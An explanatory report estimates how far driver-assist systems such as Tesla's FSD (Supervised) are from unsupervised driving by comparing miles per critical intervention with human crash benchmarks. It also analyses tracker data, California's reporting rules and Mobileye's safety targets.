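# How far driver-assist systems are from driving unsupervised, measured in miles per intervention

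## What do supervised, unsupervised and intervention mean?

A driver-assist system steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when the system errs. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is the best-known example. An unsupervised car, such as a driverless taxi, has nobody to take over. People often express the gap between the two as the miles a car would have to go between serious failures, divided by the miles it now goes between times its driver has to step in. Published values of that ratio run from about 8 to more than 10,000, partly because people count different events under the same name.

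### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task" and who handles the fallback. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them and signaling, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is what has to happen when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of its operational design domain (the roads, areas, speeds and weather it is designed for).

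Three of the levels matter here. The examples in the table come from SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who acts when it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | The human, with assistance | The human, with or without a warning | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 (conditional) | The system | The human, on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
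| 4 (high) | The system, within set conditions | The system | Local driverless taxi |

FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the person in the driver's seat is the driver even with both feet off the pedals. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives the test as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

A J3016 level describes the role the designers gave the human, not how well the system drives. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under J3016, but is neglecting that role. A Level 2 system that went a million miles without a mistake would stay at Level 2 as long as its design called for a supervisor. A prototype robotaxi that drives badly still counts as Level 4, even with an engineer behind the wheel ready to take over. The level therefore doesn't show how many errors the human has been correcting, which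 has to be measured separately.

Level 3 is hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised. In its rules for the public deployment of automated cars, *Order to Adopt* (2025), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls the human in a Level 3 car a "fallback-ready user", who must be receptive to a request to intervene and to evident failures in the vehicle. Such a person can respond to an alarm or notice a blown tire, but someone who has been reading email will not catch a mistake that triggers no alarm, such as a misread traffic light. For such mistakes, Level 3 offers little more protection than Level 4.

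Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who run the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, would drop the distinction between the two levels and ask instead whether the human's eyes must be on the road. In *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), they object that J3016 lets a Level 3 car stop in its lane when the human fails to respond, which they consider unsafe. Their scheme suits Mobileye's business, since the company sells a supervised system and wants to build eyes-off products on top of it. Still, the distinction between eyes-on and eyes-off is the one that matters for counting failures, because a human who isn't watching the road no longer catches the failures that the system doesn't announce.

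"Unsupervised" here means that nobody, in the car or watching it live, has the job of preventing a crash. People may still help the car remotely. California distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives a stuck vehicle information or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes it in real time.

### What changes when the supervisor goes

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has investigated crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes injured people. In at least some of the incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely and then started moving while the light was still red. Each car had a driver who was supposed to brake. If the driver had braked in time, the same error would have caused only a jolt and perhaps a log entry.

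Without a driver, an error that would have been corrected may instead cause a collision. Not every error would, since a car that runs a red light at an empty junction hits nothing, and how often errors would lead to collisions is a separate, hard question. Milder errors can also have worse consequences. If a supervised car hesitates behind a parked truck, its driver can tap the pedal, but a driverless car may block the lane until someone helps it.

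The crash record of a supervised system reflects both the system and the person watching it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety results for FSD (Supervised), lists more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries with no collision due to the system's performance. That is good evidence about FSD with a human watching it. To judge FSD alone, we would also need to know how often the human stepped in and what would have happened otherwise. According to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, people fail mostly through inattention, often in good weather on dull roads, while systems fail mostly in difficult surroundings, so each covers for the other. If they are right, a supervised car can have an excellent crash record even when its system is nowhere near ready to drive by itself.

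### Three words for taking over

A *disengagement* is any switch from automated to manual control, even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a driver disengages the system when she turns it off to back into her garage.

An *intervention* is a human action that corrects or overrides the system, whether or not it switches the system off. For example, if the car sits at a stop sign although the road is clear, the driver may tap the accelerator to get it moving. That counts as an intervention even though the system stays on.

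A *critical intervention* is one that the driver judges necessary to prevent a crash or a serious traffic violation. For example, the car starts to roll toward a red light and the driver brakes. In a Tesla, braking also switches the system off, so this counts as a disengagement, an intervention and a critical intervention. The garage example counts only as a disengagement, and the tap at the stop sign only as an intervention, so two people can watch the same drive and report different totals.

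The FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects drive logs from Tesla owners, defines these terms slightly differently. It uses "intervention" only for driver inputs that leave the system on, such as an accelerator tap, a turn of the scroll wheel or a turn signal. It divides disengagements into critical ones (avoiding an accident, running a red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road) and non-critical ones (a wrong lane, a courtesy to another driver, a clumsy merge). Its "critical disengagement" is therefore close to a critical intervention as defined above. A light push on the accelerator counts as an intervention, but flooring it to avoid a rear-end collision after the car brakes hard for no reason counts as a disengagement.

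Whether an intervention counts as "critical" also depends on a judgment the driver makes in about a second. A nervous driver may brake early and never learn whether the car would have stopped on its own, where a calmer driver would have waited and seen it stop. Two groups of owners with identical cars, software and roads could therefore report quite different numbers.

### What California counts, and what it stopped counting

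Companies testing automated cars in California long had to report disengagements to the state every year, and researchers relied heavily on these reports. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined the term more narrowly than everyday usage does. A deactivation of the autonomous mode was reportable if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it was reportable if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. The garage example would not have counted under these rules. Companies also had to report each car's monthly miles, the kind of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and who or what had initiated the disengagement.

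FSD (Supervised) never belonged in these reports, because the duty to file them falls on companies with a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and California law does not count a Level 2 car as autonomous. The state's current testing rules, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, limit the term to Level 3 to 5 vehicles that can drive, or are designed to drive, without a human's active control or monitoring. The rules also allow the department to consult demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when it classifies a vehicle, so the manufacturer's label does not have to decide the classification. The reports covered test fleets but not commercial driverless services, because the DMV did not require disengagement reports for operations under a deployment permit.

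Newer rules have replaced them. The California DMV announced the approval of the new rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Instead of disengagements, companies that test with a driver aboard must report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" that made the driver take over. Such a failure is a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The reports are monthly, and the duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval. Companies must report a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have ended harmlessly. Separate reports cover hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck.

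California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department made the change because disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's text is narrower, but a cautious company could easily have read it broadly, and differences in interpretation would have made companies' counts hard to compare. The new measure is also ambiguous, because it is not obvious that a "malfunction" has occurred when every component works but the software misjudges a gap in traffic. The new monthly counts and the old annual ones do not form a single series. The rules still start at Level 3, so they add no data on FSD (Supervised), and the public has to rely on figures from Tesla and from volunteers.

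### From a rate to a gap

Miles per intervention is the inverse of a rate. If a fleet drives *D* miles and its drivers intervene *N* times, the rate is *N*/*D* interventions per mile, and miles per intervention is *M* = *D*/*N*. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used California's disengagement rates in this way, as a proxy for reliability. Between December 2017 and November 2019 Waymo's test cars drove about 2.71 million miles with 224 reported disengagements. That is 0.083 per thousand miles, or one every 12,100 miles. (These were test cars with trained drivers, years ago, and the figure is no guide to either Waymo or driver assistance today.)

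Miles per intervention can't be averaged across road types the way interventions per mile can. Suppose a car goes 10,000 miles between critical interventions on highways and 1,000 in cities, and splits its miles evenly between them. Its average rate is 0.00055 interventions per mile, or about 1,800 miles per intervention, well below the 5,500 you get by averaging the two distances. The overall figure is closer to the city figure because most of the interventions happen there. A shift toward highway driving would therefore raise the overall figure even if the software didn't change.

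The reliability gap is then

*G* = *M*_required / *M*_now

where *M*_now is the present distance between failures and *M*_required is the distance that driving without a supervisor would demand. Because *G* can be anything from a single digit to many thousands, people often give its size in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which is log₁₀ *G*. A system that goes 2,000 miles between critical interventions and needs to go 200,000 has a gap of 100, and log₁₀ 100 = 2, so it is two orders of magnitude short. On the same scale a gap of 8 is 0.9 orders and a gap of 10,000 is four.

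Both distances in the formula have to refer to the same kind of event. If *M*_required counts miles between crashes and *M*_now counts miles between all disengagements, including those in garages, *G* comes out too large. Even critical interventions are only events that might have become crashes.

### Why good drives mislead

On a 10-mile trip, a driver can't tell a system that fails on average once every 2,000 miles from one that fails once every 200,000. Suppose that every mile carries the same chance of failure, 1/*M*, regardless of what happened on the miles before. The probability of finishing a trip of *d* miles without a failure is then (1 − 1/*M*)^*d*. For 10 miles, that is 0.9995¹⁰, or 99.5%, when *M* = 2,000, and 99.995% when *M* = 200,000.

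A long run of good trips doesn't help much either. About 61% of people who own the worse car will complete a hundred ten-mile trips in a row, perhaps two months of commuting, without a failure, as will 99.5% of those who own the better one. An owner with such a record has learned very little about which car they have. The operator of a large fleet would know by the end of the day, because a million ten-mile trips would produce about 5,000 failures with the worse car and about 50 with the better one.

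The constant, independent chance per mile is a simplification. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use the same model for crashes and deaths. They accept that it may not hold exactly but consider it a workable approximation in many practical cases. Real failures cluster. NHTSA found that several of the red-light incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Clustering makes personal experience an even worse guide than the arithmetic suggests, because a commuter mostly drives the same few roads and could meet a local fault repeatedly or never see it.

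As of December 2026, Tesla sells FSD (Supervised) to private owners, and several other carmakers sell Level 2 systems, most of which work on a narrower range of roads. Waymo runs driverless taxis in California and elsewhere. California's new rules let police cite the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation, as Zhou (2026) reported in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

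## How many miles do current driver-assist systems go between interventions?

In June 2026, Tesla owners who log their drives for the FSD Community Tracker were going about 1,950 miles between critical interventions on version 14 of FSD (Supervised). Nobody has published a better figure, though Tesla could. In 2025 the news site Electrek concluded that Tesla tracks miles between disengagements but keeps the number private, noting that the company claimed 4.5 billion miles of FSD data and that monthly reports mentioned the measure.

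### How a drive gets into the tracker

Elias Martinez, a Tesla owner, runs the tracker. He built it with help from a Canadian Tesla driver, according to Fortune (2025). Volunteers enter problems on the car's screen as they happen, and the car stores the entries for later upload. The most active contributors get weekly recognition, which makes logging somewhat competitive.

Each entry records what the driver did (steered, braked or pressed the accelerator) and whether the driver judged the reason critical. Drivers can also tap an icon to report a problem without taking over, and the tracker keeps those reports separate from disengagements.

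The dashboard refreshes every three hours, so a version's figure keeps changing after release. Version 13.2.9 averaged about 340 miles per critical disengagement when Fortune checked in July 2025, and 395 in a later extract. The tracker also shows a more flattering measure, the estimated share of distance driven without disengagements. It subtracts one mile from the total for each disengagement, so a car that needed a takeover every 28 miles would score 96%.

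The volunteers are a small and self-selected group. In 2024 the tracker held about 150,000 miles, Electrek reported, against the 1.6 billion that Tesla claimed, or roughly one mile in 10,000. Selection was a bigger problem than size, because a random sample of 150,000 miles would have contained some 800 critical disengagements with the software of that time, enough for a good estimate. The volunteers are mostly experienced, motivated owners in North America, and it is hard to tell whether that raises or lowers the figure. Enthusiasts may raise it by giving the car more time to correct itself or by avoiding junctions they know are difficult, while anyone who logs only eventful drives would lower it. A second community site, Teslascope, opened its own dashboard in April 2026, according to BASENOR's *Teslascope Launches Public FSD Metrics Dashboard for V14.3.1*, and this could eventually provide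 a check.

### From 128 miles to about 1,950

In 2026, Dominik Roth extracted the data behind the tracker's charts and selected the build with the most data from each major version. Version 10.12.2 went 128 miles between critical disengagements, 11.4.4 went 208, 12.6.4 went 209, 13.2.9 went 395 and 14.2.2.5 went 1,051. His last data point, 1,950 miles, covers all of version 14 as of June 2026.

The last two numbers describe much the same software, but one is nearly double the other. The figures for all v14.2 builds (1,642 miles) and all v14.3 builds (1,750 miles) fall between them. The overall v14 figure is higher than both, probably because it includes the short-lived v14.1, which had a far higher figure. For a car running v14.3, 1,750 miles is a better estimate than the overall v14 figure. The choice affects Roth's estimate that FSD falls short of driverless standards by a factor of 24.6,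 which starts from 1,950 miles.

Early figures for a new version have been unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Elon Musk praised a v13 figure of 724 highway miles per intervention. Once volunteers had logged almost twice as many miles, the highway figure was down to 624 and the figure for all roads was 489, according to Electrek. Tesla had promised that v13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as v12.5, but the tracker's data at that point showed it going 2.7 times as far.

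### The v14.1 spike

Tesla gave v14.1 only to early-access drivers, in October 2025. The tracker's figure for it reached 9,263 miles, about twenty times that of v13, and then fell by more than 80% with v14.2. Some observers concluded that the software had become much worse. The table gives the values from Roth's plotting code, with his percentages turned around to show the drives that went wrong. (His text calls the peak "9,300 city miles", but in the code 9,263 is the figure for all roads.)

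| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City only | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

Roth considered three explanations: new users, worse software and too few data.

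New users might explain the jump in critical disengagements, because v14.2 came with a 30-day free trial for about 1.5 million cars, and newcomers may take over sooner than experienced users. Roth rejected this explanation after comparing all testers with those who had driven at least 50 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement differed by no more than half a percentage point on any version. His test does rule out the most casual users as the cause, because testers who had driven at least 50 miles show the same jump, from 0.2% of drives to 1.1%. But 50 miles is only a few days of driving, so most people on a month's trial would pass the filter, and the test can't separate them from the early-access group.

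To test whether the software had gotten worse, Roth looked for people who had driven both v13 and v14. Of 387 testers, only 17 had usable figures for both. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. The sample is small and unrepresentative, because the data include no rate for anyone who had no critical disengagement on a version, which excludes the testers for whom v14 worked best. The comparison also treats v14 as a single version, so it is some evidence that v14 is better than v13 but not evidence on whether v14.2 was worse than v14.1.

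Roth accepts the third explanation, that the v14.1 figure came from a handful of unusually clean drives and fell to a realistic level as miles accumulated. One of his reasons is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves" across v14 while the mileage figure collapses. That doesn't support his explanation, because a small change in that share can produce a large change in the mileage figure. If drives average *L* miles and a small share *p* of them include a critical disengagement, miles per critical disengagement is roughly *L*/*p*. With drives of about 18 miles, 0.2% gives 9,000 miles and 1.1% gives about 1,640, close to the tracker's figures. The drop from 99.8% to 98.9% of drives without a critical disengagement therefore means that critical disengagements became more than five times as common per drive, so both measures show that something changed.

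### What one or two events can tell

Chance alone could have produced the spike only if the v14.1 figure came from almost no critical interventions. If these happen independently at a constant rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, so the observed count can be used to estimate a range for the true rate. Suppose a group drives 9,263 miles and has one critical intervention. The expected number for that distance could be as high as 5.57, which would give a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none, or as low as 0.025, which would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. Dividing the miles by these two limits gives a 95% interval for the true average distance between interventions.

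Roth doesn't say how many events lay behind the v14.1 reading. The same 9,263 miles per event would mean very different things depending on the count:

| Critical disengagements | Miles logged | 95% interval for miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,263 | 1,660 to 366,000 |
| 2 | 18,526 | 2,560 to 76,500 |
| 6 | 55,578 | 4,260 to 25,200 |
| 20 | 185,260 | 6,000 to 15,200 |

With a single event, the lower end of the interval is just above the v14.2 figure, and one more clean or unlucky drive could explain nearly all of the difference. With two events, the lower end is well above any later figure on the tracker.

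There were probably more than two critical disengagements. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*, from October 2025, put v14 at 732 miles per critical disengagement after a little over 4,000 miles, when the newest build was v14.1.4. That implies about six events and an interval of roughly 340 to 2,000 miles, which includes both the v13 figure and the latest v14 one. If those six events stayed in the record, v14.1 could have reached 9,263 miles per critical disengagement only by going more than 50,000 further miles without another. In that case, small numbers can't explain the later fall. If someone instead recoded the events or filtered them out, the tracker's counts are less stable than they look.

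The error bars on Roth's chart don't show how reliable his figures are. He describes the v14.1 interval as extremely wide, but the values he plots run from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements over 195 million miles, far more than the volunteers have driven, so it can't reflect the uncertainty from the number of events.

The best remaining explanation is that data were scarce and that who was driving, and where, changed. Early-access drivers may have had easier routes or more patience than the owners who followed. Roth also allows for this when he mentions more diverse driving conditions, but neither of his first two tests can detect it. A real decline from v14.1 to v14.2 is still possible.

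Two of his findings are better supported. Version 14 is clearly ahead of v13, although by his own figures the improvement is about four- to fivefold, not the five- to eightfold he gives. And v14.3 brought a real but milder setback, which he traces to build 14.3.2 and its rewritten compiler. The share of drives with some disengagement doubled, to 35.5%, but critical disengagements stayed flat, so a ranking by critical interventions alone would not have shown the setback. Owners complained of needless braking and navigation mistakes, and the next build showed a recovery.

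### City, highway and state

On v14.3, the city figure is 853 miles and the figure for all roads is 1,750, so the answer depends heavily on where people drive. The tracker data don't include a reliable breakdown by road type, but data from Tesla's fleet can serve as a guide. About 38% of the first 10 billion miles on FSD were on city streets, according to *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles*, a post by BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories. The city share is growing. The newsletter Motorhead (2026) found in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that non-highway driving in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% of miles in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026.

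If the volunteers also drive 42% of their miles in cities, city driving contributes 0.42/853 critical interventions per mile, most of the total of 1/1,750. The remainder implies one critical intervention about every 7,300 highway miles. At those rates, a fleet would go about 1,960 miles between critical interventions with 36% city driving and 1,750 with 42%. A change in road mix of the size Tesla reported would therefore lower the overall figure by 11% with no change in the software.

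By the same arithmetic, Roth's estimate that about 62% of the tracker's miles are city miles is too high. Critical interventions in cities can't outnumber critical interventions overall, so the city share of miles can't exceed the city miles per critical intervention divided by the overall miles per critical intervention. That limit is 49% for v14.3 (853/1,750) and 42% for v14.2. Any conversion between city miles and total miles that uses 62% will be inaccurate.

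Regions differ even more. Roth lists 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Nevada had no critical disengagements, and its listed value of 21,363 miles appears to be the distance that volunteers logged there. Roth treats such values as lower bounds, but the 95% lower bound after *D* miles with no events is only about *D*/3, because an expected count of three would still produce zero 5% of the time. That bound is about 7,100 miles for Nevada. For Tennessee, which had 5,021 miles without a critical disengagement, it is about 1,700, no better than the average.

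At the overall v14 rate, Nevada's 21,363 miles should have produced about eleven critical disengagements, so its record is still too good to be luck. Either the roads there are easier, or most of the miles come from a few volunteers who have long highway commutes and readily tolerate odd behavior from the car.

### Road tests and record streaks

Professional testers have reported much shorter distances than the tracker's headline figure. In September 2024 AMCI Testing, a company that evaluates cars, published a test of FSD v12.5 covering more than 1,000 miles in Southern California. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. AMCI counted all interventions, while the tracker's figure of 180 to 270 miles for the v12 builds covers only critical ones. For disengagements of every kind, the tracker showed 28 miles on v12.3.6. That is fairly close to AMCI's result,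 given that AMCI's testers were looking for faults and the tracker's data came from owners on familiar roads.

The same caution applies to other carmakers. Chinese companies often advertise kilometers per takeover. Unless a company says it counts only takeovers in dangerous situations, the right comparison is Tesla's 28 miles between interventions of any kind, not the 181 miles between critical interventions for the same build.

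Tesla's European results include tests on fixed routes as well as the 793,000 miles of engineering drives. The company ran more than 230,000 scenario tests in six cities, each an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk. Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. It doesn't convert encounters into miles, but if there are ten per city mile, the tests cover about 23,000 miles. With no critical events over that distance, the lower bound is about 7,700 miles between critical events. That would be much better than the tracker's city figure, but Tesla chose the routes and drove them repeatedly.

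Individual owners have reported far longer runs. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes a Model 3 owned by David Moss, a lidar salesman from Washington, that had gone 20,000 miles without intervention, after an earlier streak of about 13,000 miles had drawn attention. That is ten times the tracker's average, but the two figures are compatible because a record is the longest of many runs. If a fleet's critical interventions are spaced at random, an average of *M* miles apart, its longest clean run after *n* of them will be around *M*(ln *n* + 0.58) miles. With *M* at 1,950, a 20,000-mile run becomes likely after about 16,000 critical interventions, or some 31 million miles. Tesla's fleet has driven hundreds of times that distance, though few owners cover 20,000 miles on one software version.

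Luck alone can't explain the headline, however, because it refers to interventions of any kind. Owners on v14.2 disengaged on about 17% of their drives. At that rate, nobody would complete the roughly 1,100 average drives that make up 20,000 miles without disengaging. Moss is known for long-distance trips, which are mostly highway, and a driver with a record to protect will put up with a wrong lane or a missed exit that others would correct. An owner in the Midwest, commenting on the newsletter AGI Friday, said road trips went well but estimated at least one safety-critical disengagement a month on local trips, in under a thousand miles.

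Tesla's FSD version 14.3.3 later added a live count of miles since the last intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver watching the count grow has a reason to wait a little longer before braking. If many do, miles per intervention will rise even if the software makes the same mistakes.

### The 25-fold claim for v15

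Tesla began sending v15 to a first group of customers on November 21, 2026, and claimed a 25-fold improvement. Reports differ on what improved. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) describes a 25-fold drop in critical interventions. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases and attributes the gain to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a model of the road. Drivers could check a drop in critical interventions on the road, but better handling of critical cases could just as well be a result on a library of recorded hard situations, and we could learn little from that about how often such situations arise.

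Tesla gave no starting figure, as Nedelea points out, and no conditions. According to Faisal, Electrek estimated that v15 would go roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That is about 25 times the tracker's 1,950, so the estimate holds only if Tesla started from a similar rate and counts the same events as the volunteers. Starting from build 14.2.2.5 would give 26,000 miles, and starting from the v14.3 city figure would give 21,000. Tesla's earlier promise for v13 turned out to be about double what the tracker showed, which is a reason to treat even the lower figures as optimistic until drivers have logged some miles on v15.

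The tracker should have enough data to test the claim roughly, and fairly soon. In 2025 it held 40,000 miles for v13.2.9. Over the same distance, v15 would produce about 20 critical disengagements if it were no better than v14, and most likely one or none if it went 50,000 miles between them, a 25-fold improvement. A tenfold improvement would produce about two, and the volunteers couldn't tell it from a 25-fold one with counts that small.

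## How many miles between failures does driving without a supervisor require?

If v15 really does go 50,000 miles between critical interventions, whether that is enough to remove the supervisor depends on the target. Proposed targets range from about 30,000 miles between failures to a billion. Much of that range comes from counting different events, such as a test driver taking over, a dented bumper, a crash reported to the police, or a death.

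### How often people crash

The usual yardstick is the human driver. Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024 and had 6,180,241 police-reported crashes, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), or one crash every 533,000 miles. This is close to the familiar figure of 500,000.

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average car is in a crash more often than that. The US National Safety Council (NSC) lists 10.9 million vehicles in the police-reported crashes of 2024. It also estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in total, including unreported ones, involving 23.3 million vehicles. Dividing the year's miles by each count gives two sets of distances.

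| Kind of crash (US, 2024) | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including unreported | 251,000 | 141,000 |
| Police-reported | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| Police-reported, with injury | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| Fatal | 91 million | 59 million |

A driverless fleet that counts every crash its cars are in, including when a stopped robotaxi is hit from behind, should compare itself with the miles per vehicle involved. A fleet that counts only the crashes its cars cause should use the miles per crash, because a typical crash has about one driver at fault. People often mix the two measures. The popular figure of one minor crash every 150,000 miles is close to the table's per-vehicle figure of 141,000, while the 500,000 miles for a police-reported crash is a per-crash figure.

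Human drivers have roughly one death every 100 million miles. The 2024 rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 84 million. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates that the rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, or one every 91 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, or one every 101 million miles. The human benchmark therefore changes slowly, and a goal that a company set in 2021 would now be somewhat out of date.

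All of these figures are averages over every road, driver and vehicle in the country, including motorcyclists, who made up 16% of the people killed in 2024. A company can also choose a more severe kind of crash as its baseline. Tesla, for example, counts vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed a tow.

### Crashes nobody reports

Drivers who scrape a bumper often exchange phone numbers and leave. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimate that police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property, or of 32% of crashes that injure someone. To correct the official count, we divide each type by the share that does get reported. With the 2024 figures, that gives

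4,467,244 / 0.40 + 1,676,700 / 0.68 + 36,297 ≈ 13.7 million crashes,

or one every 241,000 miles. (The last term is fatal crashes, which need no correction because NHTSA counts them all.) The result is close to the 251,000 miles that follow from NSC's estimate.

The correction is less certain than this agreement suggests. In a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes, of which about 30%, after weighting, had gone unreported. A similar survey in 1981 found 47%. People have a crash of some kind every 373,000 miles if the 30% figure is right, or every 282,000 if the 47% figure is. The human distance between crashes of any severity is therefore known only to be somewhere around 240,000 to 370,000 miles.

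The correction matters because automated cars carry cameras and sensors that can record even a light touch. A driverless fleet that had a crash of any kind every 250,000 miles and reported them all would look about twice as dangerous as human drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 533,000 miles, when it might be just as safe. The problem mostly goes away for serious crashes because, as Blincoe and colleagues note, unreported injury crashes tend to involve only minor or moderate injuries.

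### Shashua's 50,000 hours

Amnon Shashua of Mobileye sets a far higher target than human performance. Spencer (2021), in *Intel outlines AV limits of perception*, reports the calculation he gave at the CES trade show in January 2021:

1. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million crashes, which is roughly one crash every 500,000 miles.
2. A driver is at fault in half of them, so there is one at-fault crash every million miles.
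3. At an average of 20 mph, a million miles takes 50,000 hours.

These 50,000 hours are a mean time between failures, the average number of operating hours from one failure to the next. Shashua then imagined 50,000 robotaxis that drive as well as people. Together they drive 50,000 hours every hour, so on average one of them causes a crash every hour. He thought no business could sustain that and no regulator would approve it, and concluded that the cars "have to be 1,000 times better". That means 50 million hours between at-fault crashes, or a billion miles at 20 mph.

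Halving the crash rate for fault in step 2 is a mistake, because dividing all miles by all crashes already counts each crash once, however many cars were in it. If each crash has one driver at fault, people cause a crash every 500,000 miles, not every million. Halving would make sense only if Shashua had started from the miles per vehicle involved in a crash, which is about 300,000. Without the halving, people driving at 20 mph cause a crash about every 25,000 hours, and his fleet would cause two crashes an hour.

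In an earlier version, Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua didn't halve the number of crashes to account for fault but assumed a speed of 10 mph, so he also arrived at 50,000 hours. The distance is half that of the later version, and a thousandfold improvement on it comes to 500 million miles. He also described the six million crashes as accidents with injuries, but only about 1.7 million of the 2024 crashes injured anyone. A benchmark based on injury crashes would be nearly 200,000 hours at 10 mph.

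A target in miles doesn't depend on the speed chosen, as long as any conversion to hours and back uses the same speed. But at the same risk per mile, a fleet that averages 20 mph crashes twice as often as a fleet of the same size that averages 10 mph, because it covers twice as many miles in an hour.

### Does a bigger fleet need safer cars?

The fleet in the earlier version has 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, for a daily total of 500,000 hours. Shashua expects an accident every day if the cars are ten times better than people, every week if they are a hundred times better (every ten days, by exact division), and every quarter if they are a thousand times better. He calls the daily accident unbearable for an operator, but grants that it would be a huge achievement for society if all cars were ten times better.

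That concession shows the weakness in the argument. A fleet's crash count grows with its miles, but the risk per mile stays the same. If the 50,000 cars in the CES version drove five hours a day at 20 mph, they would cover five million miles a day and, at Shashua's human rate, cause five crashes, as many as people driving the same miles. Passengers and pedestrians would be as safe as before, but one company's cars would have caused all five crashes.

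The distance an operator needs between crashes, on this reasoning, is

*M*_required = fleet miles per year / crashes per year the operator can tolerate

so the factor of 1,000 depends on fleet size and on patience. An operator with 500 cars on the same schedule, each as good as a human driver, would cause a crash only every 20 days, and might decide that it needs little improvement. At the other extreme, if driverless cars drove all of America's miles and caused one crash every billion miles, there would be about nine crashes a day. By Shashua's standard that is intolerable, though nearly all of today's crashes would be gone.

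Crash costs are less of an obstacle than he suggests. Blincoe and colleagues put the economic cost of all US crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, or about ten cents for every mile driven. An operator whose cars crashed as often as people do would face a similar cost per mile, which is serious but small compared with a taxi fare. The total cost would grow with the fleet, but revenue would grow too.

Public reaction is a better reason for caution. About one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal, so if a company's cars caused one such crash every hour, with the usual share of fatal ones, they would cause a fatal crash about once a week. People might not accept that from a single company even if the drivers it replaced had killed just as many. The cars also share software, so a fault can appear in thousands of them at once. These are good reasons to want cars several times better than human drivers,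 perhaps many times better for a very large fleet, but they don't determine exactly how many times better.

### What Mobileye asks for now

Mobileye has since set a much lower minimum. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a mean time between failures at least as good as the statistics for human drivers. Shashua had ruled out merely matching human drivers in the earlier text.

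They also require that the system eliminate "unreasonable risk" and that its maker say openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, because an average can hide unacceptable behavior. A car could match the human crash rate by never speeding or getting distracted, yet still occasionally hit a pedestrian in clear daylight whom any attentive driver would have seen. Most people would not want such a car on the road, whatever its average crash rate.

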